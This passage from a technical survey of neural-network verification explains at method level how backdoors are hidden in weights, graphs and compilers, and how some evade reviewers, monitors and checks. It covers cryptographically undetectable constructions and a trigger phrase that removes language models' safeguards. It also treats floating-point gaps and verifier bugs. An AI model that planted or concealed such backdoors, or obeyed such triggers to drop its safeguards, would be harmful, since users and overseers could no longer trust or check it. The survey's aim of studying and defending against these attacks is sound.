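Zhang and colleagues also built larger sets, each containing five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. The paraphrases differed by up to 3,500 times the radius of the small box. On BERT-tiny, a very small language model, their method had proved that the most-attended token stays the same throughout the small box for both heads in the first layer. For the paraphrase sets, it could prove this in at most 57% of cases. The sets also exclude paraphrases with more or fewer tokens than the original, because their embeddings form a tensor of a different shape.

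If each word in a 30-word sentence can be any of five synonyms, including the original, there are about 10^21 possible sentences, far too many to test. Ladner and Althoff instead take the smallest convex region that contains the embeddings of each word's synonyms. Together, these regions cover all 10^21 sentences. They also include mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any word, so a verifier may fail because of a point that no text can produce.

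A box that contains a sentence and its paraphrases may also contain sentences that mean something else. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP describes each sentence with 30 numbers. Suppose two of those numbers are (0, 0) for one sentence and (1, 1) for a paraphrase. The smallest box that contains both also contains (1, 0), which might belong to a sentence with a completely different meaning. A smaller box might leave out the paraphrase. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, call this mismatch between a geometric region and the meaning of the sentences in it the embedding gap. The verified network in safeNLP has only about 4,000 parameters, and the proof does not cover the separate program that turns sentences into numbers.

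Even with a perfect set of paraphrases, an analysis cannot prove a property that is false. Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym from the WordNet dictionary database, and GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21% of cases. Some of these changes may be harmless, since several words can continue a sentence equally well and a synonym can slightly change its meaning. An analyst of a language model therefore has to specify which output changes matter as well as which inputs count as equivalent.

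## Backdoors in graphs and weights

Ordinary tests rarely include a backdoor's trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small pattern in the corner of an image. Static analysis covers every input, but whether it finds the backdoor depends on where the attacker hid it and which property the analyst tries to prove.

### Weights, graph and compiler

The best-known backdoors are in the weights. In BadNets, an attack from 2017, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels. The network learns to associate the trigger with the changed labels, but its graph is the same as a clean network's.

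In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues put the backdoor in the graph instead of the weights. They added a few operators that disrupt the network's internal values when a small checkerboard pattern appears in the input. These operators have no learned weights, so training cannot change them. To test this, the team discarded all the weights of three backdoored image classifiers and retrained them on photographs of celebrities. Retraining removed the backdoors from the two classifiers that had carried them in their weights. The third, whose backdoor was in the graph, still labelled everybody as Will Smith whenever the checkerboard appeared, and its accuracy fell to chance.

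This first design could corrupt a network's output but could not choose what replaced it. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) removed that limit in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, which describes 12 types of architectural backdoor. These typically add about nine lines of code and 5% to the running time. When the team trained networks with and without a backdoor from the same random seed, the weights were bit-for-bit identical, so inspecting them would not reveal the backdoor.

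An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the graph of a finished model. The security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced one such technique, ShadowLogic. The company reports that in tests on two open language models, Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, a trigger phrase at the start of a prompt removed the models' safeguards with a success rate above 60%. It also says the backdoor survives later changes to the model and conversion to other file formats.

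The third hiding place is the compiler, which translates the graph into machine instructions. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor that a malicious compiler inserts into a clean model. In tests, the backdoor worked on every triggered input and did not reduce accuracy on other inputs. In a compiled version of the language model BERT, it added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000. According to the paper, detecting the backdoor from the compiled model is intractable in general, though possible for someone who already knows the precise attack.

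| Location | What the model file shows | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | An ordinary graph with different numbers | The backdoor is gone |
| Graph | Extra operators | The backdoor remains |
| Compiler | Nothing | The compiler inserts it again |

### A backdoor that breaks no stated property

Suppose an attacker changes the digit network so that it computes

y = (1 − d(x)) f(x) + d(x) t.

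Here f(x) is the honest network's list of ten scores, and t is a fixed list that favours the digit the attacker wants. The detector d(x) is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The properties from earlier sections hardly change:

| Property | Honest network | With the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the scores | [B, 10] | [B, 10] |
| Each row of scores depends on one image only | Yes | Yes |
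| Bound on serial depth | 20 | 22, if the detector is shallower than the network |
| Every score lies between −5 and 5 | Yes | Yes, if the numbers in t do |

A sound analyser can therefore correctly certify the backdoored network for all of these properties. The Batch Isolation Checker rejected the batch backdoor without being given the trigger, because the backdoor broke non-interference, which the analyst had stated in advance. To rule out wrong answers in the same way, an analyst would have to state which digit each possible image shows, and the graph doesn't contain this information.

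The attacker's control over this network is a structural property, because an image with the trigger gets the scores t whatever the weights in f are. An analyst who knew the trigger could prove this in one pass. An analyst who only suspected the node d could use a solver to try to prove that d always outputs zero. For a simple trigger, the solver would probably find a counterexample, an image containing the trigger. But the analyst first has to pick out d from thousands of other nodes, and an attacker can choose a detector that no solver can handle.

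Local robustness is a partial exception. If a verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to 0.2 cannot alter an image's class, no trigger within that limit works on that image, no matter who trained the network. But the proof does not cover a trigger that turns a few black pixels white, because that changes each of them by 1.

### Searching the graph for suspicious parts

Given a trusted reference graph R, an analyst can require the supplied graph G to compute the same function as R for every input and every setting of the weights. The backdoor violates this requirement. If the two graphs contain the same operators in the same arrangement, the proof of equivalence is immediate. But popular architectures often have no single reference. Langford and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official version of ResNet18, an image classifier, differs from both the original paper's version and a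 popular community version. Flagging every difference would therefore often raise false alarms. A match also doesn't establish that the reference is trustworthy or that the weights are free of backdoors.

A list of permitted operators can keep out custom code. Such a list might have stopped the first architectural backdoor, which used operations that ONNX did not support. But ordinary operators are enough to build a backdoor, because an attacker can combine them into logic gates, which can compute any yes-or-no function of the input. The later backdoors by Langford and colleagues use only common components.

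Searching for unusual branches has a similar weakness. *ONNX-BACKDOOR*, a description of the threat by the security company JFrog, mentions conditional paths that run only for certain inputs. The formula for y above has no such path, because the network always computes both terms and multiplies one of them by zero.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed the more specific check of rejecting any graph with a path from input to output that avoids all learned weights. Their backdoor needed such a path, since training could otherwise have cancelled it. Langford and colleagues then built a backdoor that reads only the network's final scores and reacts to an unusual combination of classes. Every path to it goes through the learned layers, so the graph passes the check. The check can also reject graphs without backdoors, because some language models compare each token with a fixed padding code and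 use the result to mask attention.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also suggest using interval analysis to find components whose outputs always stay between the same constants. Softmax outputs always lie between 0 and 1, so this check would also flag ordinary attention layers unless the analyst listed exceptions. The team did not measure detection or false-alarm rates for either check. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), automated design tools make the problem harder by producing increasingly complex graphs.

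### How often people and programs find them

Two small studies tested whether people can spot a backdoor in the code that defines a network. Langford and colleagues gave 11 participants, mostly undergraduates and doctoral students, two minutes for each network. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues recruited 14 machine-learning practitioners for *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026). Each practitioner reviewed a clean and a backdoored version of two models that process images and text, BLIP and Qwen3-VL.

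The 14 practitioners first had 15 minutes to choose the version they preferred, with no warning about backdoors. Eight chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL, ten chose the backdoored BLIP, and nobody raised a security concern. The team then told them there might be a backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. In practice the task would be harder, because a reviewer would first have to find the right file.

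Briglia and colleagues also built a program that monitors the model as it runs. When the trigger appears in the input, their backdoor adds a fixed vector to the model's internal values, which disturbs the usual similarity between one layer's values and the next layer's. The program learns the normal pattern of similarity from clean inputs and reports deviations.

| Method | Backdoors detected | False alarms |
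|---|---|---|
| Langford and colleagues' participants | 37% of 30 viewings | 40% of 25 viewings of clean networks |
| Briglia and colleagues' participants, after the warning | 1 of 28 viewings | Several, but no count |
| Run-time monitor, BLIP | 92.4% of 1,500 triggered inputs | 9.93% of clean inputs |
| Run-time monitor, Qwen3-VL | All 500 triggered inputs | 2.6% of clean inputs |

The monitor's rates are measured per input, not per network as the participants' rates are. The monitor can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it, and even then false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one request in 10,000 contained the trigger, a million requests to Qwen3-VL would produce about 100 correct alarms and 26,000 false ones. The alarms still help an investigator, because a follow-up analysis identified the trigger word as the main cause in 499 of the 500 triggered prompts.

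Langford and colleagues report that, in early 2024, language models were better than their human participants at finding backdoors. Models have become much better at reading code since then, so a new test would probably give higher detection rates. But failing to find a backdoor would still not prove that there is none, and attackers can use the same models to check how well they have hidden a backdoor.

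### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An attacker with a secret key can flip the class of any input by changing it slightly.

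Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check it. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a signature on the rest, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Someone who can only send queries will practically never produce a valid signature by chance, so their queries are very unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

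An analyst with the model file can find the backdoor more easily than one who can only query the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, which would be unusual in an image classifier. Even so, no efficient solver could produce an input that triggers the backdoor.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the complete network and its training data. It covers networks with one hidden layer of the form

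h(x) = sign(Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random from a normal distribution and learns only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows the same procedure but chooses the gᵢ so that adding a secret vector k to any input x changes every gᵢ · x by a whole number plus almost exactly one half. Since cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu), every term changes sign, and so does the answer.

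Detecting the pattern in the gᵢ would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Earlier work showed that this problem is as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for one hidden layer of ReLUs relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph.

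These white-box results do not cover a Transformer, or any network whose hidden layers all learn from data. They also leave open whether the key lets its owner do anything others cannot. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the backdoor provides.

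Their own construction works for deep networks when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m values, the remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets the trainer change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. An attacker could use it to make a classifier treat a harmful file as harmless.

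If n is much larger than m, even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the backdoored networks from honest ones. Honest networks also contain such pairs of inputs, because the first layer maps a huge number of different inputs into a small space. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can find these pairs efficiently without the trainer's secret. The two kinds of network differ almost entirely in what the trainer knows, which no analysis of the graph or the weights can reveal.

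| Construction | What the detector has | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosines | The whole network and training data | One hidden layer of cosines with random vectors | Lattice problems are hard in the worst case |
| Random ReLUs | The whole network and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Planted cliques are hard to find |
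| Bogdanov and colleagues | The whole network and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and its existence is the weakest assumption on which most cryptography can rest.

### The consequence for robustness certificates

Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a significant obstacle to certifying robustness. A sound verifier can never certify that a backdoored network is robust to changes as large as the backdoor's, because every input to such a network has a close neighbour with the opposite class. If an efficient sound verifier often certified honestly trained cosine networks as robust to changes of that size, its results would distinguish them from backdoored ones, contradicting the theorem. An efficient sound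 verifier for this kind of network must therefore almost always return "don't know", even when the network is robust and has no backdoor.

By the same argument, if a training method produces networks that an efficient verifier can usually certify, as certified training aims to do, nobody can plant in them an undetectable backdoor whose triggers lie within the certified distance. The theorem does not apply to branch and bound, because it may take exponential time.

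### Whether the assumptions still hold

In 2026, AI systems found several new attacks on cryptography. In November, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves some problems on structured lattices much faster than earlier methods as the lattices grow. The Cryptography Incident Review Group examined Anthropic's claims and reported in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of its other results strengthen the case for them. The cosine construction relies on arbitrary lattices, not the special structure that the attack exploits, so its assumption still stands. The attack also doesn't affect the planted clique problem.

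One-way functions are harder to rule out, because every candidate would have to fail. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but the backdoor works with essentially any secure signature scheme. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected systems, but said the US government's standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not rule out one-way functions either, because its algorithm for 3-SAT is subexponential, not polynomial.

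### Backdoors from poisoned data

An attacker who can only poison the training data gets no cryptographic protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the examples. The attack works only if training can teach the model this rule, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training.

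Kaneko tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, hiding a secret key in the trigger rule. When the key was simple, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not set off the backdoor, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. The constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues avoid the theorem's limit because the attacker controls the random numbers or the network itself.

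### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the obvious method, training the model a little further, can fail. Any network can be rewritten as a slightly deeper one that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves unchanged. A user would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

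Smoothing is more promising. The user runs the model on the input many times, adding new random noise each time, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change made by the trigger, the average is almost the same with or without the trigger. This works no matter how the attacker built the model. But the user has to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and too much noise makes the answers worse. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger.

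*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove some backdoors by using known properties of the correct answers. Suppose the correct function satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with all arithmetic modulo a fixed number. To find f(x), the user picks a random r, queries the model at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own is a random input, so it is very unlikely to contain the trigger, even if x does. If the model is wrong on one input in 1,000, the result has at most a 1 in 500 chance of being wrong for any x, and repeating this with new random values of r reduces the error further.

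The method works without access to the graph or the weights, but it requires an equation that the correct answers satisfy. Nobody has such an equation for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or whether a model should refuse a request.

A customer can also try to prevent the backdoor by demanding a proof that the trainer ran the agreed program on the agreed data. In the cosine construction, the attacker runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so the proof must cover those too, or the customer must supply them. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the proof doesn't help a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the program.

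## The gap between the analysed graph and the running model

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a GPU runs it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2^24 (16,777,216) is 2^24 + 2, so adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24 again. In double precision, the 64-bit format, this first happens at 2^53.

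| Sum, from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the additions also affects the result in double precision. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes a test that adds four numbers and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is zero, but the test produced 102 different results, all smaller than 10^−16.

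Rounding errors are small and seldom matter on their own. But GPU software orders its additions for speed, and the order, which affects the rounding, can vary with the hardware, software library and batch size. A certificate about the real-number function may therefore be false for some of the programs that compute it.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain f(x), the network's output in real arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output in r(x, E), the set of results the deployed program can produce for input x in environment E. The environment includes the number format, the rounding rule and every order of operations that might occur. Running the verifier in higher precision doesn't make it practically sound, because that only gives better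 bounds on f(x).

Interval analysis is practically sound if it adds numbers in the same order and format as the deployed program, and rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. Each interval then contains the corresponding floating-point result, and the next addition preserves this. If the orders differ, the guarantee can fail, as Szász and colleagues prove with the numbers 1, 1 and 2^24. An analysis that starts with 1 + 1 makes no rounding errors and returns an interval containing only 2^24 + 2. A program that starts with 2^24 + 1 rounds each sum back to 2^24, which is outside the interval.

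Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve the problem. For 2^24 and three copies of 1.25, adding the largest first gives 2^24 + 6, while adding the smallest first gives 2^24 + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the highest or lowest result is NP-hard in general. Zonotopes and linear bounds don't solve the problem either. On a sum of constants, linear bounds reduce to interval arithmetic, and the small margin that zonotope tools add for rounding can be too small.

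Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verification to be prohibitively expensive without strong assumptions about the environment. However, an analyst can avoid searching for the worst order by accepting looser bounds. If a program adds n products whose sizes total S, the rounding error in single precision is at most about

n × 2^−24 × S

for every order, provided that nothing overflows and the hardware rounds each operation to single precision or better. For 1, 1 and 2^24, this gives a margin of about 3, which is enough to cover the missing result. For a neuron in the digit network that adds 784 products with a total size of 100, the margin is about 0.005. The margins accumulate from layer to layer, and formats with fewer bits need much larger ones, so this method suits small networks best.

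### Networks that detect their environment

To test existing verifiers, Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the environment they run in. They started with a handwritten digit classifier and added a few neurons that sum fixed numbers. The sum depends on the precision or order of the additions, and some values of it shift all class scores by one position. The network is 98.11% accurate in one environment and 0.11% accurate in another.

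The trigger is a property of the computer, so the input contains nothing suspicious. A developer who tests the network on one machine may see only normal behaviour. The team ran the networks that detect order in all eight combinations of two software libraries, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They also tested eight verifiers on these networks, one of them in three configurations. Since shifting the scores changes almost every answer, a practically sound verifier should not certify any image as robust.

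| What the network detects | Where the wrong answers appeared | Verifiers that missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | In the chosen format, 32-bit or 64-bit | 8 of 8 |
| Order, easy to cover with intervals | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 8 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 settings | 4 of 8 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 settings | 8 of 8 |

DeepPoly, DeepZ (a zonotope method) and two tools built on them passed the harder test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of additions may have happened to cover the wrong answer. The failures on the hardest network are weaker evidence than the failures on precision, because none of the eight settings produced the harmful order of additions. The team replies that nobody can list all the orders a complex system might use, so a verifier should cover them all.

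These networks would be easy to spot because the added neurons have enormous weights. The experiment mainly shows how little a real-number certificate guarantees about a network from an untrusted source. For an ordinary network, rounding matters most when the certified margin between two classes is very small.

### Answers that depend on the server's load

Proofs that ignore the weights face the same gap. If a graph keeps each user's data in a separate row, one user's data cannot affect another's result in real-number arithmetic. On a server, however, other users' requests can change how many rows the GPU processes together, which can change the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

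When a batch has many rows, each GPU core can add up a whole row. When it has only a few, most cores would be idle, so the kernel may split each row's sum among several cores and then combine the partial sums. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a large matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. One result changed by 1,669, which was less than one part in a million of the total absolute value of the products in each sum, about two billion.

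Such an error can change a language model's answer. The lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though the model always output the most likely next token. The first 102 tokens were the same every time, but then 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

A language model can give different results for the same input because the batch size changes with how many other people are using the server. Many engineers had blamed GPU cores that finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that the operations a model needs to generate text normally avoid this problem, so processing exactly the same batch twice gives exactly the same results.

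To remove it, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each row in the same order whatever the batch size. This required changes to normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. For attention, the usual method divides the stored tokens into as many pieces as the GPU needs to stay busy, so 1,000 tokens might be split into four pieces of 250. The new kernel instead fixes the piece size, for example at 256, which gives three full pieces and one of 232.

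With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 texts took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the lab had not yet optimised the kernels much. The serving program SGLang builds on this work, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). The results can still change with a different GPU or software version.

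Thinking Machines Lab notes that the variation does not come from information leaking between requests. Nor does it contradict the Batch Isolation Checker's certificates, which cover one set of shapes at a time and treat the shapes as public. But a malicious network could make the variation much more serious. One network by Szász and colleagues was 0.11% accurate on a GPU with a batch of one image and 98.11% with a batch of ten. Its added neurons never combine data from different images, so the label rules give no reason to reject it. Yet if a server ran this network, someone could switch another user's answers from wrong to right by sending extra requests, and switch them back by stopping. The checker's proof assumes that the compiler preserves what the graph computes, and here rounding alone breaks that assumption.

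### Mistakes in the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on it, but a report that a property holds usually comes without evidence. The VNN-COMP organisers therefore have to rely on other tools to expose a false report.

In the regular track of the 2026 competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave a total of 1,135 incorrect results. Agate, an early-stage tool, produced 955 of them, partly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT produced 94, nnenum 58 and the other five tools 28 between them. The total combines false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples, so the number of false proofs is unknown.

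A low count of incorrect results doesn't show that a tool is sound. SobolBox estimates a network's range from sample inputs and a search for extreme outputs, and its developer describes its claims of proof as "high-confidence but unsound". But Ladner and colleagues list 204 proved properties for it and only two incorrect results. On the vision Transformer tasks, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Its proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. In 2023 another verifier, Marabou, also reported proofs for every property in this benchmark, and the organisers later found its results unsound.

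Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Past competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the limits on the input. In the earlier network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the true maximum is 2, so the claim that y is always below 2.00001 is true. But if the rules allow x₁ to be 1.0001, y reaches 2.0002 and the claim appears to be false. One tool could prove the claim and another refute it, and the organisers might have to accept both answers.

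Since 2026 the input must satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample cannot be used to penalise another tool that reported a proof. In the example, x₁ = 1 gives y = 2, which is close enough to 2.00001 to count as a counterexample and earn points, even though the claim is true. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference output is itself rounded.

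A more direct test is to give verifiers false properties whose counterexamples are known but hard to find. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) planted 206 such counterexamples in 26 small networks. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby, and kept only the counterexamples that strong automated searches failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these properties is wrong.

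The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two shared a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes their linear bounds. The bug affected average pooling, which replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library treated all windows as lying side by side without overlapping, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, for networks where they don't. On one of these networks, both tools reported proofs of every false property, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. The developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's errors may come from its connection to an outside optimisation program, but nobody has identified the exact cause.

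VNN-COMP adopted a version of this test. Kaulen and colleagues explain that every property in the 2025 version was false, so any claimed proof was suspect. The 2026 version also contains properties that hold, which makes it harder for a tool to pass by never reporting a proof. In that version, α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect result and NeuralSAT gave eight.

### Proofs that a small program can check

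A verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check, so the user doesn't have to trust the whole verifier. For the claim that y is below 2.5 in the small network above, the proof could list the three cases that branch and bound ends with, and for each one a linear formula showing that y is at most 2. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input and repeats the arithmetic for each bound. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases. If a bug in the verifier produces a wrong bound, the check fails. A hard property may need millions of cases, though, so the proof can be very large.

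The user still has to trust the checker and the code that reads the network and the property. The proof also applies only to real-number arithmetic unless its bounds allow for rounding. According to Zhou and colleagues, each proof-producing verifier is tied to one base verifier, so it can't be used to test most other tools. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP.

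A proof may also be correct but apply to a different network from the one that runs. A developer typically writes a model in PyTorch and exports it to ONNX, and the verifier then converts it into its own format. Any of these steps can change how the edges of an image are padded, which tokens a mask hides or which dimension holds the batch. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining the model inside the proof assistant Lean and using a single graph to run, train and verify it.

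Each operator in TorchLean has one definition that works with different kinds of numbers. With real numbers, it gives the function that appears in theorems. With a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic, it gives a floating-point result whose properties can be proved in Lean. Intervals and linear bounds use transfer rules tied to the same definition. Outside programs can supply bounds, but Lean accepts them only after checking them against the graph.

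This is much slower and somewhat less precise. In one step of designing a controller, the bit-by-bit arithmetic took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long as ordinary Python code (0.015 seconds). On 30 properties of a small digit classifier, the linear bounds in Lean proved 6, while outside programs whose results Lean had not checked reported 13.

Even the six checked results depend on some trusted code. A Python script converted the network and the properties for Lean, and the check used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, which its proof system can't reason about. TorchLean can also call GPU kernels for speed, but it does not verify them. George and colleagues state the assumption that each kernel matches its definition, and engineers can test this for particular shapes, number formats and orders of addition.

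### Proving that two graphs agree

Before a model runs, a compiler usually merges operators, and large models also have to be divided among several GPUs. A checker can try to prove that the resulting graph computes the same function as the original. Because it can check each compiled model separately, nobody has to prove that the compiler is always correct.

Suppose an engineer divides the second layer of the digit network between two GPUs. Its input h has 120 numbers, so each GPU gets 60 of them, together with the matching 60 rows of W2:

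h W2 = h₁ W2₁ + h₂ W2₂.

In real-number arithmetic, the two sides are equal for all inputs and weights, so the equivalence is structural and still holds after retraining. The proof would fail if the program did not add the second GPU's part. It would also fail if a malicious compiler had inserted a backdoor that changed the function, provided the checker examined the graph after that step.

Fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, process the tokens in blocks instead of computing the whole table of scores at once. In TorchLean, George and colleagues prove that this blockwise calculation equals ordinary attention, including the mask. The theorem covers only the mathematical description of the method, and the GPU code that carries it out is assumed to be correct.

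Two graphs that are provably equal over the real numbers can still give different floating-point results. In the networks that detect the order of additions, every order gives the same real-number sum, so an equivalence checker would treat a version that classifies digits correctly as equivalent to one that gets nearly all of them wrong. Requiring bit-identical results would catch the difference, but it would also rule out most of the reordering that makes compiled models fast. A compromise is to prove the graphs equal over the real numbers and separately bound the rounding error of each.

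### Fixed-point arithmetic

Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the problem of order by storing each number as a whole number of steps of a fixed size, such as 1/256. Adding these numbers is integer addition, which gives the same total in any order as long as the result fits in the available bits. Szász and colleagues mention it as a way to achieve practically sound verification, because the rounding errors from converting a network to fixed point have known limits.

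Suppose the pixels and weights in the first layer of the digit network are 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. A neuron adds 784 products, each no larger than 16,384 in size, so the sum is at most 12,845,056 in size. This fits in a 32-bit integer, which can hold values above two billion. This bound holds for every image and every setting of the weights, and the sum doesn't depend on the batch size or on how the GPU divides the work.

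The program still rounds when it converts the 32-bit sums back to 8 bits, and the analysis has to include that rounding. The conversion scale must also not depend on other users' data, or the leak through dynamic quantization returns. The method is harder to apply to a language model, because softmax and normalisation involve exponentials, divisions and square roots. Many quantized models keep these steps in floating point, so a verifier still has to account for their rounding and order of operations.

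## Certificates compared with mechanistic explanations

Even a certificate that accounts for every rounding error proves only the specified property. It doesn't explain why a model gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations by trying to find the computations inside the trained network that produce a behaviour, and to describe them in terms people can understand.

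### Features and interpretability circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in a model's internal values that predicts the presence of a concept and influences what the model does about it. The simplest such structure is a direction. If h is the vector of internal values at one token, many methods assume that

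h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

where φ₁ to φₘ are the directions of the features and α₁ to αₘ are their strengths at that token, most of them zero.

A network can have more features than neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron responds to all three features and the second to two of them, so neither has a clear meaning. But if only one feature is active at a time, an analyst can identify it by taking the dot product of h with each direction, since only the active feature's is positive. It is still a hypothesis that large models generally store concepts this way. Barez and colleagues list successes, such as changing a model's behaviour by adding a single direction, but also concepts that no single direction describes well.

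An interpretability circuit is a subgraph of the model thought to produce a particular behaviour. Its nodes can be operators, such as attention heads, or features. Some researchers look for one circuit behind a whole task, while others trace how the model produces its answer to a single prompt.

### Replacing activations to test causes

A feature that is active whenever a model does something might be a by-product rather than a cause. To find out, researchers replace some of the model's activations (the values it computes for a given input) and see whether the output changes.

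The result depends on the replacement. In the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both ReLUs output 1 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so y is 2. Suppose a researcher replaces the output of the second ReLU:

| Replacement | New value | y |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 |
| The average, with both inputs spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| The value for another input, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1 | 1 | 2 |

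The second ReLU appears to supply half of the answer, a third of it, or none, depending on the kind of replacement used. Researchers use all three kinds on language models.

Researchers also test a whole circuit by replacing the signals that come from outside it, letting the circuit run normally, and comparing the output with that of the complete model. A closer match means the circuit is more faithful.

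### Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a replacement for the layers that process each token separately. It has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run the replacement on a prompt, copying the attention weights from the original model. Wherever the replacement's values differ from the original's, add an "error node" to make up the difference.
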